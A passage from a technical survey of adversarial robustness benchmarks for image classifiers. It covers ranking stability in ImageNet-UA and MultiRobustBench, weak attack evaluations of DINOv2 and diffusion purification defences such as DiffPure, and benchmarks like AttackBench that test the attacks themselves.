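Applying this to ImageNet-UA shows more precisely how much a lead depends on one attack. DINOv2 is 38.1 points ahead of ViT-base on Kaleidoscope but a total of 22.8 points behind on the other seven attacks, so it leads only if Kaleidoscope counts for at least 60% as much as each of the others. All of L2 training's lead comes from JPEG, but it is hard to remove by reweighting because it holds as long as JPEG counts for about 4% as much as each other attack.

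Zhang and Hardt searched for the mix of noise that changed a benchmark's ranking of models most, measuring the change as the share of model pairs that swapped order. Across the benchmarks they studied, this share had a correlation of 0.96 with diversity, which ranges from 0, when all of a benchmark's tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings are unrelated. The plotted points include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, and these extremes probably strengthen the correlation.

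OpenLLM, a varied set of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst mix of noise swapped 54% of its model pairs. GLUE, whose language tasks are more alike, had a diversity of 0.16, and 11% of its pairs swapped. Even with this low diversity, one model on GLUE moved 72% of the way across the ranking. The test for eleven ordinal benchmarks added weaker models to a ranking of the top fifth. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61, but in more than half of these benchmarks some model moved at least halfway across the ranking.

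By the same formula, the eight ImageNet-UA attacks have a diversity of about 0.49 on the ten models, between the values for GLUE and OpenLLM. This figure would change with a different selection of models.

The ranking is unstable partly because the test includes different kinds of attack, which also makes it useful. Eight variants of an L-infinity attack would give a very stable ranking but reveal little about robustness to other distortions. Unlike adding label noise, removing Kaleidoscope is a relevant change, because it discards the evidence that DINOv2 recognises objects behind coloured polygons far better than its rivals do. When such a removal changes the ranking, the models have different strengths, which a single ranking describes badly.

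### What to report

Evaluators should publish the accuracy of every model under every attack. Anyone can then recompute the ranking without running a model and inspect doubtful values such as the 6.9. *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a Python package from Hardt's research group, has tools for measuring a benchmark's diversity and sensitivity.

A results table should list each model's overall rank alongside its best and worst rank when each attack is left out in turn. For DINOv2, those would be first and third. Kendall's τ between the full and reduced rankings summarizes the whole list well, but it can stay high even when a different model takes first place. It is still 0.91 when Kaleidoscope is left out.

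Removing attacks one at a time can also miss a ranking's dependence on several similar attacks. If a suite contained two attacks much like Kaleidoscope, DINOv2 could keep its lead when either was removed but lose it when both were. Evaluators should therefore also remove related attacks as a group, choosing attacks on which the models' scores are correlated.

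## MultiRobustBench: ranking defences on 180 attacks

In a suite of eight attacks such as UA2, a single attack can decide which model ranks first. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranked 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on 180 attacks, made up of nine attack types at 20 sizes each. Each type still makes up about a ninth of the average score, compared with an eighth in UA2. The larger suite mainly adds information about attack strength, which UA2 fixes at one size per attack. The benchmark also includes a formal account of what a defender knows beforehand and a separate leaderboard for the worst attack.

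### A game with two sets of attacks

Dai and colleagues describe an evaluation as a game between a defender and an attacker. An "attack" in this game is one type at one size, so L2 at 0.5 and L2 at 0.51 are different attacks. The game has three steps:

1. The environment fixes a set K of attacks that can occur at test time, a knowledge set K_learner of attacks that the defender knows about, and a threshold γ.
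2. The defender produces a model h, using the training images and information about the attacks in K_learner only. This limit also covers model selection, so an attack used for tuning belongs in the knowledge set.
3. The defender wins if the model's error over K is close enough to the lowest error that any model of the permitted kind could reach:

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}(h;K)}{\min_{h^*}\mathrm{err}(h^*;K)}\le\gamma.$$

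The error over K can be an average over the attacks, the largest error on any of them, or a list with one error and one threshold per attack.

If the two sets are equal, the defender has full knowledge. Maini and colleagues worked in this setting, training and testing on the same three norms. If the sets overlap only partly, the defender has partial knowledge. If they don't overlap, the defender has no knowledge, as when an attacker puts a patch over part of an image and the model was prepared only for faint pixel changes.

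Dai and colleagues place unforeseen attacks under partial knowledge, because a real attacker can still use the old attacks as well as new ones. This category is very wide, covering both a defender who knows all but one of the test attacks and a defender who knows only one. They also list perceptual adversarial training (PAT) under partial knowledge, because its designers tested it on attacks absent from training. By the definition above, a test with only such attacks would be a no-knowledge test, and PAT has partial knowledge only if K also includes the perceptual attack it trained on. Readers therefore need to see both sets of attacks to judge how unforeseen a test was.

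### The competitiveness ratio

The competitiveness ratio, or CR, compares a model's accuracy under each attack with the best accuracy that any model could reach under that attack, written acc*(P). The two leaderboards use its average and its minimum:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_{P\in K}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\cdot\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

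Every attack has the same weight in the average, and unaltered images count as one more attack, of size zero, which makes 181.

Suppose the best possible accuracies under three attacks are 80, 60 and 10%, and a model reaches 64, 6 and 4%. Its ratios are 80, 10 and 40%, so its average CR is 43.3 and its worst-case CR is 10. The model's accuracy is lowest under the third attack, but its worst-case CR comes from the second, where a much higher accuracy was possible. Dividing the sum of the model's accuracies by the sum of the best ones, as UAR does with ATA, would give 49.3. Dai and colleagues considered that version and another that divides the model's lowest accuracy by the lowest of the best accuracies, which gives 40 here. They chose the per-attack ratios because they considered them easier to interpret.

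Like worst-attack accuracy, the worst-case CR is not a union score, since it assumes one attack for all images.

### The reference models

The true value of acc* is unknown, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by adversarial training. For each attack, they train three ResNet-18 networks, a small standard design, for 100 epochs. They keep the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set from each run and average the three accuracies. Choosing epochs on the test set makes the reference accuracies slightly too high, which in turn makes every defence's score slightly too low.

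As with UAR, a score can exceed 100 either because a stronger network beats the reference or because the reference was badly trained. Dai and colleagues consider the first case useful because the score then reflects the benefit of a better architecture.

Averaging the ratios also makes the score sensitive to references near zero, a problem that UAR reduces by dividing one sum by another. If a reference has 1% accuracy and a defence has 3%, that attack adds 1.7 points to the average over 181 ratios. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always predicts "cat" is right on 10% of the images whatever the attacker does, and would score over 100 on any attack whose reference is below 10%. When Dai and colleagues ranked the defences by a ratio of sums instead, the top three by average stayed the same, so near-zero references probably do not determine which defences lead the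 average ranking.

### The stability constant

Each leaderboard also gives a stability constant, which is meant to show whether accuracy drops abruptly between an attack the defender knew and another of similar difficulty. The difficulty s(P) of an attack is the error rate of its ResNet-18 reference. For each pair made up of a known attack P₁ and a different test attack P₂ whose difficulties differ by at most α, the change in accuracy is divided by the change in difficulty. The constant is the largest result:

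$$\mathrm{SC}=\max_{\text{pairs}}\frac{|a_1-a_2|}{|s_1-s_2|}.$$

Here a₁ and a₂ are the model's accuracies under the two attacks in a pair, and s₁ and s₂ are the attacks' difficulties.

The leaderboard sets α at 3 percentage points, and lower constants are better. Suppose a model has 66% accuracy under a known L2 attack and 46% under a warp, and the references have error rates of 31% and 32%. Dividing the 20-point gap in accuracy by the 1-point gap in reference error gives 20 for this pair. If the second reference's error rate were 31.1%, the same pair would give 200.

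This sensitivity dominates the published values. PAT has a constant of 5,823. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so the reference accuracies for the pair of attacks that sets this constant must differ by less than 0.02 points, or fewer than two of the 10,000 test images. A difference that small is almost certainly chance. The constants of the four models trained only against L2 are 457.71, 904.71, 940.29 and 1,110, and are all consistent with a single reference gap of 7 predictions out of 30,000 over three runs. If that is the gap, the models' accuracies changed by an ordinary 10.7 to 25.9 points between the two attacks, and the constants are large because the gap is tiny.

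Constants are therefore comparable only between models with the same training attacks, as Dai and colleagues also advise. Manifold regularisation, a defence that trains with random noise instead of attacks, has a constant of only 1.75. Its knowledge set contains only unaltered images, and few attacks are about as easy as those images. When α is 1 point, its constant falls to zero.

### The attacks and the models

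The suite has nine types of attack: three Lp attacks, two JPEG attacks (one with an L1 limit and one with an L-infinity limit), Elastic, the warping attack StAdv, the recolouring attack ReColorAdv, and an LPIPS attack. The LPIPS attack counts an image as broken if either PPGD or LPA succeeds. Each type has 20 evenly spaced sizes. The table shows the range for each type and the size that leaderboard models used if they trained on it.

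| Attack | Step between sizes | Largest size | Size used in training | Test sizes above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.5 | 30 | 7.84 | 15 |
| L2 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| L-infinity | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 14 |
| LPIPS | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| StAdv | 0.005 | 0.1 | – | – |
| ReColorAdv | 0.005 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Elastic | 0.05 | 1 | – | – |
| L1 JPEG | 1 | 20 | – | – |
| L-infinity JPEG | 0.01 | 0.2 | – | – |

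MultiRobustBench tests 16 models against each of 180 attacks. Six of the models were adversarially trained against a single Lp attack, and five were trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. The other five are PAT, manifold regularisation and three models that add variation regularisation to adversarial training.

No model trained on more than 11.6% of the 181 attacks, counting unaltered images as one, but this percentage understates how closely the suite resembles the training attacks. A model trained on all three Lp norms has seen 8.84% of the attacks, yet a third of the suite consists of those three types at various sizes, and the JPEG attacks tend to behave like Lp attacks too. The average CR includes both known and unknown types, so it doesn't measure held-out robustness alone. A model with a CR of 90 on its three training types and 57 on the other six would average 68,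 about the same as the leader. The website charts the two groups separately for each defence, and these charts are more relevant to unforeseen attacks than the overall rank.

### The two leaderboards

The table shows the top three models of each board as published in 2023.

| Board and place | Method | Trained against | Clean accuracy | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1 | Meta Noise Generation, extra data | L1, L2, L-infinity | 88.87% | 67.76 |
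| Average, 2 | L2 training with 1 million generated images | L2 | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3 | Meta Noise Generation | L1, L2, L-infinity | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1 | Variation regularisation | LPIPS | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2 | PAT | LPIPS | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3 | Manifold regularisation | random noise | 72.14% | 2.47 |

The three models with the best worst-case scores rank 4th to 6th on the average leaderboard and have the lowest clean accuracy of all 16 models. Dai and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness. Three models with nearly equal clean accuracy are weak evidence for that, especially since the worst-case scores are all so low.

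A score of 3.30 means that the best model classifies at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, because acc* cannot exceed 100%. The classifier that always answers "cat" would have a worst-case CR of at least 10. Dai and colleagues are referring to this worst-case comparison when they say that every defence does worse than random guessing.

The order at the top of the worst-case leaderboard is fragile. Dai and colleagues report that dividing the lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy reverses the top three, which would put manifold regularisation first. The leading method, variation regularisation, comes from three of the benchmark's designers, but it leads PAT by only 0.26 points. The benchmark tests one trained network per method.

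On the average leaderboard, the leader is 2.32 points ahead of the second model. By the previous section's arithmetic, removing one attack type would reverse their order if the leader's advantage on that type averaged more than about 21 points. An advantage that large is a realistic possibility, since the second model trained on L2 alone and the leader on three norms. Using 180 attacks therefore does little to prevent the ranking from depending on one type.

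Attacks that move pixels are the hardest for these defences. The best average CR is 38.48 on Elastic, from an L-infinity-trained model ranked seventh overall, and 50.35 on StAdv, from PAT. None of the top three defences on the average leaderboard has the best score on either attack. Poorly trained Elastic and StAdv references cannot explain these low ratios, because a weak reference would have raised them.

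### Longer training, larger networks and more data

Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks to study single design choices. One was a ResNet-18 trained with PAT for 200 epochs and tested every five. Its average CR generally rose during training while its worst-case CR fell. The drop came entirely from Elastic, since the worst-case CR for every other attack type was higher late in training than early on. Adding Elastic at size 0.7 to the training attacks barely changed the curves, so in this case training on the attack did not prevent the decline.

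With L-infinity or L2 training, the worst-case CR fell within the first 50 epochs and then levelled off. Dai and colleagues explain that an untrained network guesses at random, which gives it about 10% accuracy under any attack. Training makes it more accurate in general but also gives an attacker something to exploit. Stopping training early to protect the worst-case score would partly preserve random guessing.

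The smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally had higher CR than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 under all the training methods tested. Dai and colleagues suspect that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on. In ImageNet-UA, larger ConvNeXt-V2 models mostly had higher UA2 scores, but those models had no adversarial training. The two results are compatible if size helps recognition in general and adversarial training uses some of the extra capacity to fit the training attack.

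Adding a million generated images raised the average CR for every training method. Worst-case CR stayed about the same with PAT and L-infinity training, fell with L2 training, and rose with training on all three norms. With PAT, the images clearly reduced worst-case CR on StAdv and ReColorAdv. This network's average reached 69.14, which the paper calls the best result so far. However, the paper also states that these scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard because the experiments use weaker Lp attacks to save time, so 69.14 does not establish a new record over 67.76.

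### How much the largest sizes matter

Removing attacks from the suite can raise the worst-case CR but never lower it. A score of 3.30 could therefore be due to a few extreme attack sizes, and Dai and colleagues published no ranking that excludes those sizes.

The ranges in the table suggest that large attack sizes strongly affect the scores. The largest L2 attack is five times the size used in training, and the largest L-infinity attack changes pixel values by up to 25.5 steps out of 255, compared with 8 in training. An L2 model trained at 0.5 may have almost no accuracy left at 2.5, while the reference trained at 2.5 keeps some. If the reference had 20% accuracy and the model 0.5%, this attack, in the same norm the model trained on, would limit its worst-case CR to at most 2.5. Such a score would show that the model's robustness ends somewhere beyond the training size, but would reveal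 little about its robustness to new types of attack.

The models trained on LPIPS, by contrast, were trained at a limit of 1, while the LPIPS test stops at 0.5, so the suite never tests them beyond their training range for that attack type. This may be one reason two of them lead the worst-case leaderboard.

Dividing by acc* gives some protection against impossible attack sizes. If no network could withstand a given warp, the reference would fail too, and the ratio would not be especially low. Still, the reference is trained for that exact attack type and size, so a defence meant to handle every attack may never match it at extreme sizes.

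For the networks trained with PAT, the paper's breakdown by attack type suggests that Elastic is the main cause of the low scores. A warp of 0.05 should hardly affect any trained network, so the ratio must fall as the warp grows, and its minimum is probably at or near the largest size. If ε counts pixels, as in the 2019 attack, that size allows shifts of at most one pixel in each direction. People would have no trouble with such an image, so a failure there would be a real weakness.

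The worst-case result is therefore good evidence that current defences have severe gaps, but weak evidence about how they compare at moderate attack sizes. The website plots accuracy against attack size for each defence and attack type. Recalculating the minimum ratio over only the lower half of the size range, or only up to the training size, would show how much of the 3.30 is due to the largest attacks.

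### RobustBench and CARBEN

Croce and colleagues describe RobustBench as having separate leaderboards for L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions, with each model ranked under the threat model it was trained for. The L-infinity limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. These leaderboards measure progress on a known attack more reliably than MultiRobustBench does, but a model's rank on one of them gives no information about its robustness to held-out attack types.

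*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines an L-infinity attack with a rotation and changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and optimises both their order and their strength. Its leaderboard ranks models by accuracy under all six together. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) gives the limits for CIFAR-10, which include any shift of hue, rotations of up to 10 degrees and L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255.

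Hsiung and colleagues compared rankings of the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard. The AutoAttack ranking had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the ranking under the full combination and 0.16 with the ranking under the five changes without L-infinity noise. They conclude that Lp evaluation alone is biased and incomplete. With only ten models, though, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.8. The ten best models also have similar AutoAttack accuracy, which makes their ranks unstable. The comparison therefore shows that the rankings can differ but gives little indication of how much.

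Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN uses only one strength per component, and that its changes of colour and angle apply to the whole image and are much weaker than StAdv and ReColorAdv, which can treat different pixels or colours differently. Unlike CARBEN, their own benchmark applies each attack type alone, so it never tests a recoloured image that is also warped. A defence could therefore do well on one benchmark and fail on the other.

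In April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity board, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. None of the 99 entries came from a venue later than 2024, so the board had probably received few recent defences. The board ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy, so a model that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack was in second place because an attack adapted to it had lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

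In December 2025, MultiRobustBench still covered nine attack types and only CIFAR-10. Its website had added a column for compute and invited people to submit new defences and attacks. The scores of 67.76 and 3.30 date from 2023, and newer models may have beaten them. CARBEN's 2022 paper also invited submissions, but which model now leads that benchmark and whether it is still maintained are unconfirmed.

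### Excluded defences and the cost of testing

MultiRobustBench adopts three restrictions from RobustBench. A model must have useful gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain the reasons:

- Without gradients, an evaluator must fall back on weaker black-box attacks or write an attack for the particular defence, which is hard to standardise.
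- A randomised model can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. The usual remedy, averaging gradients over many random runs, is sometimes not enough.
- If a defence solves an optimisation problem for each input, backpropagating through that process is very expensive or impractical, and evaluators usually need hand-made loss functions.

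MultiRobustBench acknowledges that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard and plans to lift them when reliable standard tests exist. The exclusions are sensible for a ranking, since otherwise a defence could reach first place by making the attacks fail without being robust. But the low worst-case scores apply only to deterministic, training-based defences.

The benchmark is also limited by the computation it requires. The references alone take 543 training runs if three networks are trained for each of the 180 attacks and three more for unaltered images, and a new attack type would add 60. To reduce testing time, Dai and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest size that breaks each image. With 20 sizes, this takes at most five attack runs per type instead of 20, or 45 per image for the whole suite instead of 180. This assumes that an image broken at one size is also broken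 at every larger size. The assumption holds if the perturbation sets are nested and the attack always finds a successful perturbation when one exists, but a real attack can succeed at one size and fail at the next.

Even with this saving, Dai and colleagues say that evaluating large networks and datasets such as ImageNet takes a great deal of compute. They also run only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both of which use gradients. They omit the random search that exposed k-Winners-Take-All, so a defence with masked gradients could keep an inflated score on the Lp attacks. RobustBench, which runs all four, lists a ResNet-18 with manifold regularisation at 1.35% robust accuracy. The third-placed model on MultiRobustBench is also a ResNet-18 with manifold regularisation, but it is a different model, with a clean accuracy of 72.14% rather than 90.84%. The RobustBench result is still a reason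 to run the full AutoAttack on the third-placed model before trusting its rank.

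## When the held-out attack is too weak

DINOv2, which leads the ImageNet-UA ranking, has failed a check of this kind. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Kang and colleagues attacked it under an L-infinity limit, first with the benchmark's own PGD settings and then with AutoAttack's two self-adjusting versions of PGD, APGD-CE and APGD-T. APGD-T aims at particular wrong classes. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet for the large DINOv2 model and for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 8/255.

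| Size | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, APGD-CE and APGD-T | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, APGD-CE | DINOv2, APGD-CE and APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

At 4/255, the stronger attacks reduce DINOv2's accuracy from 15.3% to zero, while the ResNet-50 loses only about 5 points. The PGD results had already suggested that PGD was too weak against DINOv2. Quadrupling the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 roughly halved the ResNet-50's accuracy but lowered DINOv2's by only 2.3 points. An attacker with a larger limit can still use every smaller perturbation and many new ones, so a search that gains almost nothing from a larger limit is probably stuck.

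It is less clear why PGD missed these errors. It took 50 steps of 0.004, enough to cross the allowed range several times, so the total step length was not the limit. APGD-CE alone found nearly all the errors that PGD missed. If the benchmark's PGD also used the cross-entropy loss, as is usual, the weakness was mainly in its search procedure rather than its loss.

A weak search can also reverse the ranking of two models. On ImageNet-100 at 8/255, DINOv2 had 37.7% accuracy under PGD and the ResNet-50 had 15.7%. Under the stronger attacks, DINOv2 had 0.0% and the ResNet-50 had 13.6%.

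### What this means for the UA2 ranking

The eight core attacks behind UA2 also rely on PGD, and Kang and colleagues did not rerun them with a stronger optimiser. The check therefore shows that DINOv2 has no robustness to L-infinity attacks of these sizes, but not how much of its UA2 score of 27.7 reflects real robustness.

Two of DINOv2's eight accuracies look doubtful. The first is its 14.3% under JPEG. DINOv2's apparent L-infinity robustness came from a failed search, and the other models in the main results with no L-infinity robustness score zero under JPEG. If DINOv2's true JPEG accuracy is also zero, its UA2 falls to 25.9, almost level with the 25.8 of the adversarially trained ViT-base. A better search would probably lower ViT-base's score a little too.

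DINOv2's lead comes from its 46.2% accuracy under Kaleidoscope. In the side experiment on 1,000 images, a small ViT had 47.7% accuracy when the attack's random polygons were left unoptimised and 4.7% after optimisation. A small ConvNeXt-V2 fell from 60.7% to 3.5%. DINOv2's accuracy under the optimised attack is therefore close to the small ViT's under the unoptimised one. DINOv2 may be better at recognising images despite the polygons, or PGD may have done little to strengthen the attack against it. Running the unoptimised attack on DINOv2 would help to distinguish these explanations.

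### Why new attacks are often weak

Researchers have spent years improving the search for Lp perturbations, and many groups have tested the results. A new attack usually has one search method and one implementation, written by its inventors.

A held-out attack's settings may not suit every model. Kang and colleagues ran extensive sweeps to find effective step sizes, and chose values for the core ImageNet attacks ranging from 0.0024 for JPEG to 1 for Pixel. But they list only one step size per attack for all three distortion levels. The same list includes their L-infinity PGD, which still missed every remaining error in DINOv2.

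An attack can also take too few steps for its step size. On CIFAR-10, Wood takes 70 steps of 0.000625, so it can move each latent variable by at most 0.044. The allowed range is −0.05 to 0.05 at the medium level and −0.1 to 0.1 at the high level, so a search that starts near one end cannot reach the other. The ImageNet version takes larger steps and doesn't have this problem.

An attack may also be too weak because it uses a single loss function and a single starting point. A loss can stop giving useful gradients once a network is very confident, and a search from one start may get stuck where small changes no longer help. The small variation in UA2 between random seeds doesn't rule this out, since a search that fails for the same reason every time also gives stable scores.

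Attacks that render a distortion can be difficult to optimise in ways that pixel attacks aren't. Wood passes its latent variables through a sine function, which rises and falls repeatedly, so a gradient step may lead to a nearby peak of the loss and miss a higher one further away. Other attacks, such as Polkadot and Kaleidoscope, optimise the size or look of their shapes but not their positions, so a defence that survives them might still have failed if the shapes had been moved.

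An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how much the search method matters. They replaced gradients with a randomised grid search that made 1,000 forward passes per image. UA2 was 74.1 with the grid search and 7.2 with gradients, even though most of the gradient attacks use fewer than 200 forward and backward passes. An evaluator with only the grid search would have concluded that the model was highly robust.

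Beating random search is still a low standard. PGD reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 86.1% on clean images to 15.3%, which would have looked successful if nobody had tried a stronger attack.

### Why a reference model does not correct the error

UAR and the competitiveness ratio divide a model's accuracy by that of a reference trained on the same attack. It might seem that a weak attack would inflate both numbers and leave the ratio about right. Suppose the true accuracies are a for the model and r for the reference, and the weak search misses errors on a further share u of the images for the model and v for the reference. The measured score is

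$$100\cdot\frac{a+u}{r+v}.$$

This equals the true score, 100·a/r, only if the search inflates both accuracies in the same proportion. Otherwise, the two scores can differ widely. With the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the reference on ImageNet-100 at 8/255, DINOv2 scores 100 × 37.7/15.7, or 240, under PGD and zero under the stronger attacks.

A weak held-out attack tends to inflate measured robustness unevenly across defences, because adversarial training makes a model easier to evaluate in some ways. The reference model has already been exposed to the attack's search during training, and PGD is usually almost as strong as AutoAttack on such networks. The same search may fail completely against a different kind of defence.

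The opposite error occurs when the search is so weak that the reference learns only to defeat it, as Mądry and colleagues' networks did with FGSM. The reference accuracy is then far too high, so every genuine defence gets a score that is too low.

### Purification: a defence against unseen attacks

The most prominent case of a weak evaluation concerns a defence whose main selling point was robustness to attacks it had never seen. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which cleans an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure works as follows:

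1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the incoming image. If x is the image and z the noise, the result is √α·x + √(1 − α)·z, where a smaller α means more noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps.
3. Pass the result to the classifier.

The noise is meant to mask the attacker's perturbation while leaving enough of the image for the diffusion model to restore. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier trains on attacked images, so DiffPure makes no assumption about the form of the attack. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The proof supports the idea but doesn't show that the distributions get close enough before the noise also hides the object.

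On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 70.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, 70.9% under L2 attacks at 1 and 55.0% under the warping attack StAdv. PAT-self, the perceptual defence of Laidlaw and colleagues, had 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4% under the same three attacks. With a larger classifier, DiffPure reached 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same size adversarially trained without extra data.

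DiffPure is difficult to attack well because the attacker needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. The defence is also random, so they averaged gradients over 20 runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). They attacked only 512 images because the attack takes so much computation.

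### What better gradients did to the results

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the adjoint method because, although exact in theory, it depends in practice on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Their alternative, the surrogate process, removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. The shorter process fits in memory, so the attack can backpropagate through it directly and use the result as an approximate gradient for the full defence.

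They also tested four other defences. GDMP is a diffusion purifier, ADP uses a closely related denoising model, and DISCO and SODEF use other methods. Earlier evaluations of several of these had relied on BPDA, which runs the defence normally but uses a simpler substitute for its gradient. For purifiers, this gradient is usually computed as if the cleaned image were identical to the input. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks at 8/255.

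| Defence | Earlier gradient | Accuracy | Better gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | Surrogate | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | Direct | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | Direct | 0.00% |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.76% | Direct | 49.28% |

SODEF lowered the accuracy of its underlying classifier, which was 53.69% without the defence. When evaluated with the adjoint gradient, the defence had appeared to raise accuracy by 4 points.

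AutoAttack overstated DiffPure's robustness. With the surrogate gradient, it left 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of such automatic attacks on purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. An attack that reliably tests one kind of defence can therefore be a poor test of another. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT and direct backpropagation through the whole defence, or through the surrogate process when there isn't enough memory.

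DiffPure kept most of its robustness to small L2 attacks, with 79.45% accuracy at a size of 0.5. But its accuracy at 8/255 was about 47%, far below the 65% of the adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat. The StAdv figure, the only one of the three from outside the Lp family, also came from adjoint gradients, so it needs the same re-evaluation before anyone cites it as evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks.

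Later work supports the lower figure. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating intermediate results, and measured 45.83% for DiffPure. This is close to Lee and Kim's result, so their shortcut doesn't seem to have weakened the attack much. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact gradients and PGD, and found DiffPure and GDMP less robust than their designers had claimed. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attacks that backpropagate through the full denoising chain can break these defences.

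*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA performs so badly against diffusion purifiers. The paper compared what different purifiers do to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change them, so BPDA can treat the purifier as if it did nothing and still get a usable gradient. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, so this approximation no longer matches what they do.

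*Keep It Real* (2025) shows the same effect within one small experiment. An attack at 8/255 that took its gradients from a U-Net left a diffusion purifier at 69% accuracy, about the same as with no attack. When PGD through the whole defence was run on 64 correctly classified images, the defence still classified an average of 28.1% of them correctly. Including the images it got wrong before the attack, its accuracy was about 20%. The successful attack took two days on two high-end GPUs, which helps explain why designers settle for attacks that need less compute.

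The problem also affects defences for AI agents that process images of pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple transformations on 60 pages. When the attacker did not know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker knew which transformation the agent applied, accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise.

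### AttackBench: testing the attacks

AttackBench, which Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, ranks attacks by how close they come to the best known result. It covers 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack has the same budget of forward and backward passes, and the benchmark records the best perturbation each attack finds, even if the attack's last step is worse.

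For each model, AttackBench plots accuracy against distortion size and combines the curves for all the attacks into a single lower curve, which shows the best known attack at each size. An attack's optimality is high if its own curve is close to the combined curve. The final score averages optimality over the models, so an attack that works on only one kind of model ranks low.

Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack can be much weaker in one software library than in another. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. They trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed or mishandled class labels. APGD is a well-known algorithm with public reference code, but users of a new fog or snow attack usually have no second version to compare it with, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed.

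### Adversarial Frontiers: choosing an ensemble

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, although two mediocre attacks may find different errors. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds ensembles from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation found for image x, the accuracy at size ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. One run therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε, whereas a run of AutoAttack gives one point on it.

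They measure an attack by the area under this curve, which is smaller for stronger attacks. Let A₀ be the area if the attack never succeeded, Aₐ the area for attack a and A* the area for the whole pool of attacks combined. The attack's optimality on one model is

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{A_0-A_a}{A_0-A^*}.$$

An attack that does as well as the full pool scores 1. A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the run, or extension of a run, that raises average optimality most per pass through the model. The available runs include random restarts and searches aimed at nine different wrong classes. The resulting ensembles use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image.

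Scionis and colleagues used 17 defences to choose the ensembles and 13 others to test them. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups. They held out models rather than attacks, but the precaution is also relevant to new attacks, because settings tuned on a few networks may fail on others.

The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out defences. A positive difference means the ensemble found more errors at the standard attack size.

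| Norm | Optimality at least as high | Robust accuracy at least as low | Mean difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 |
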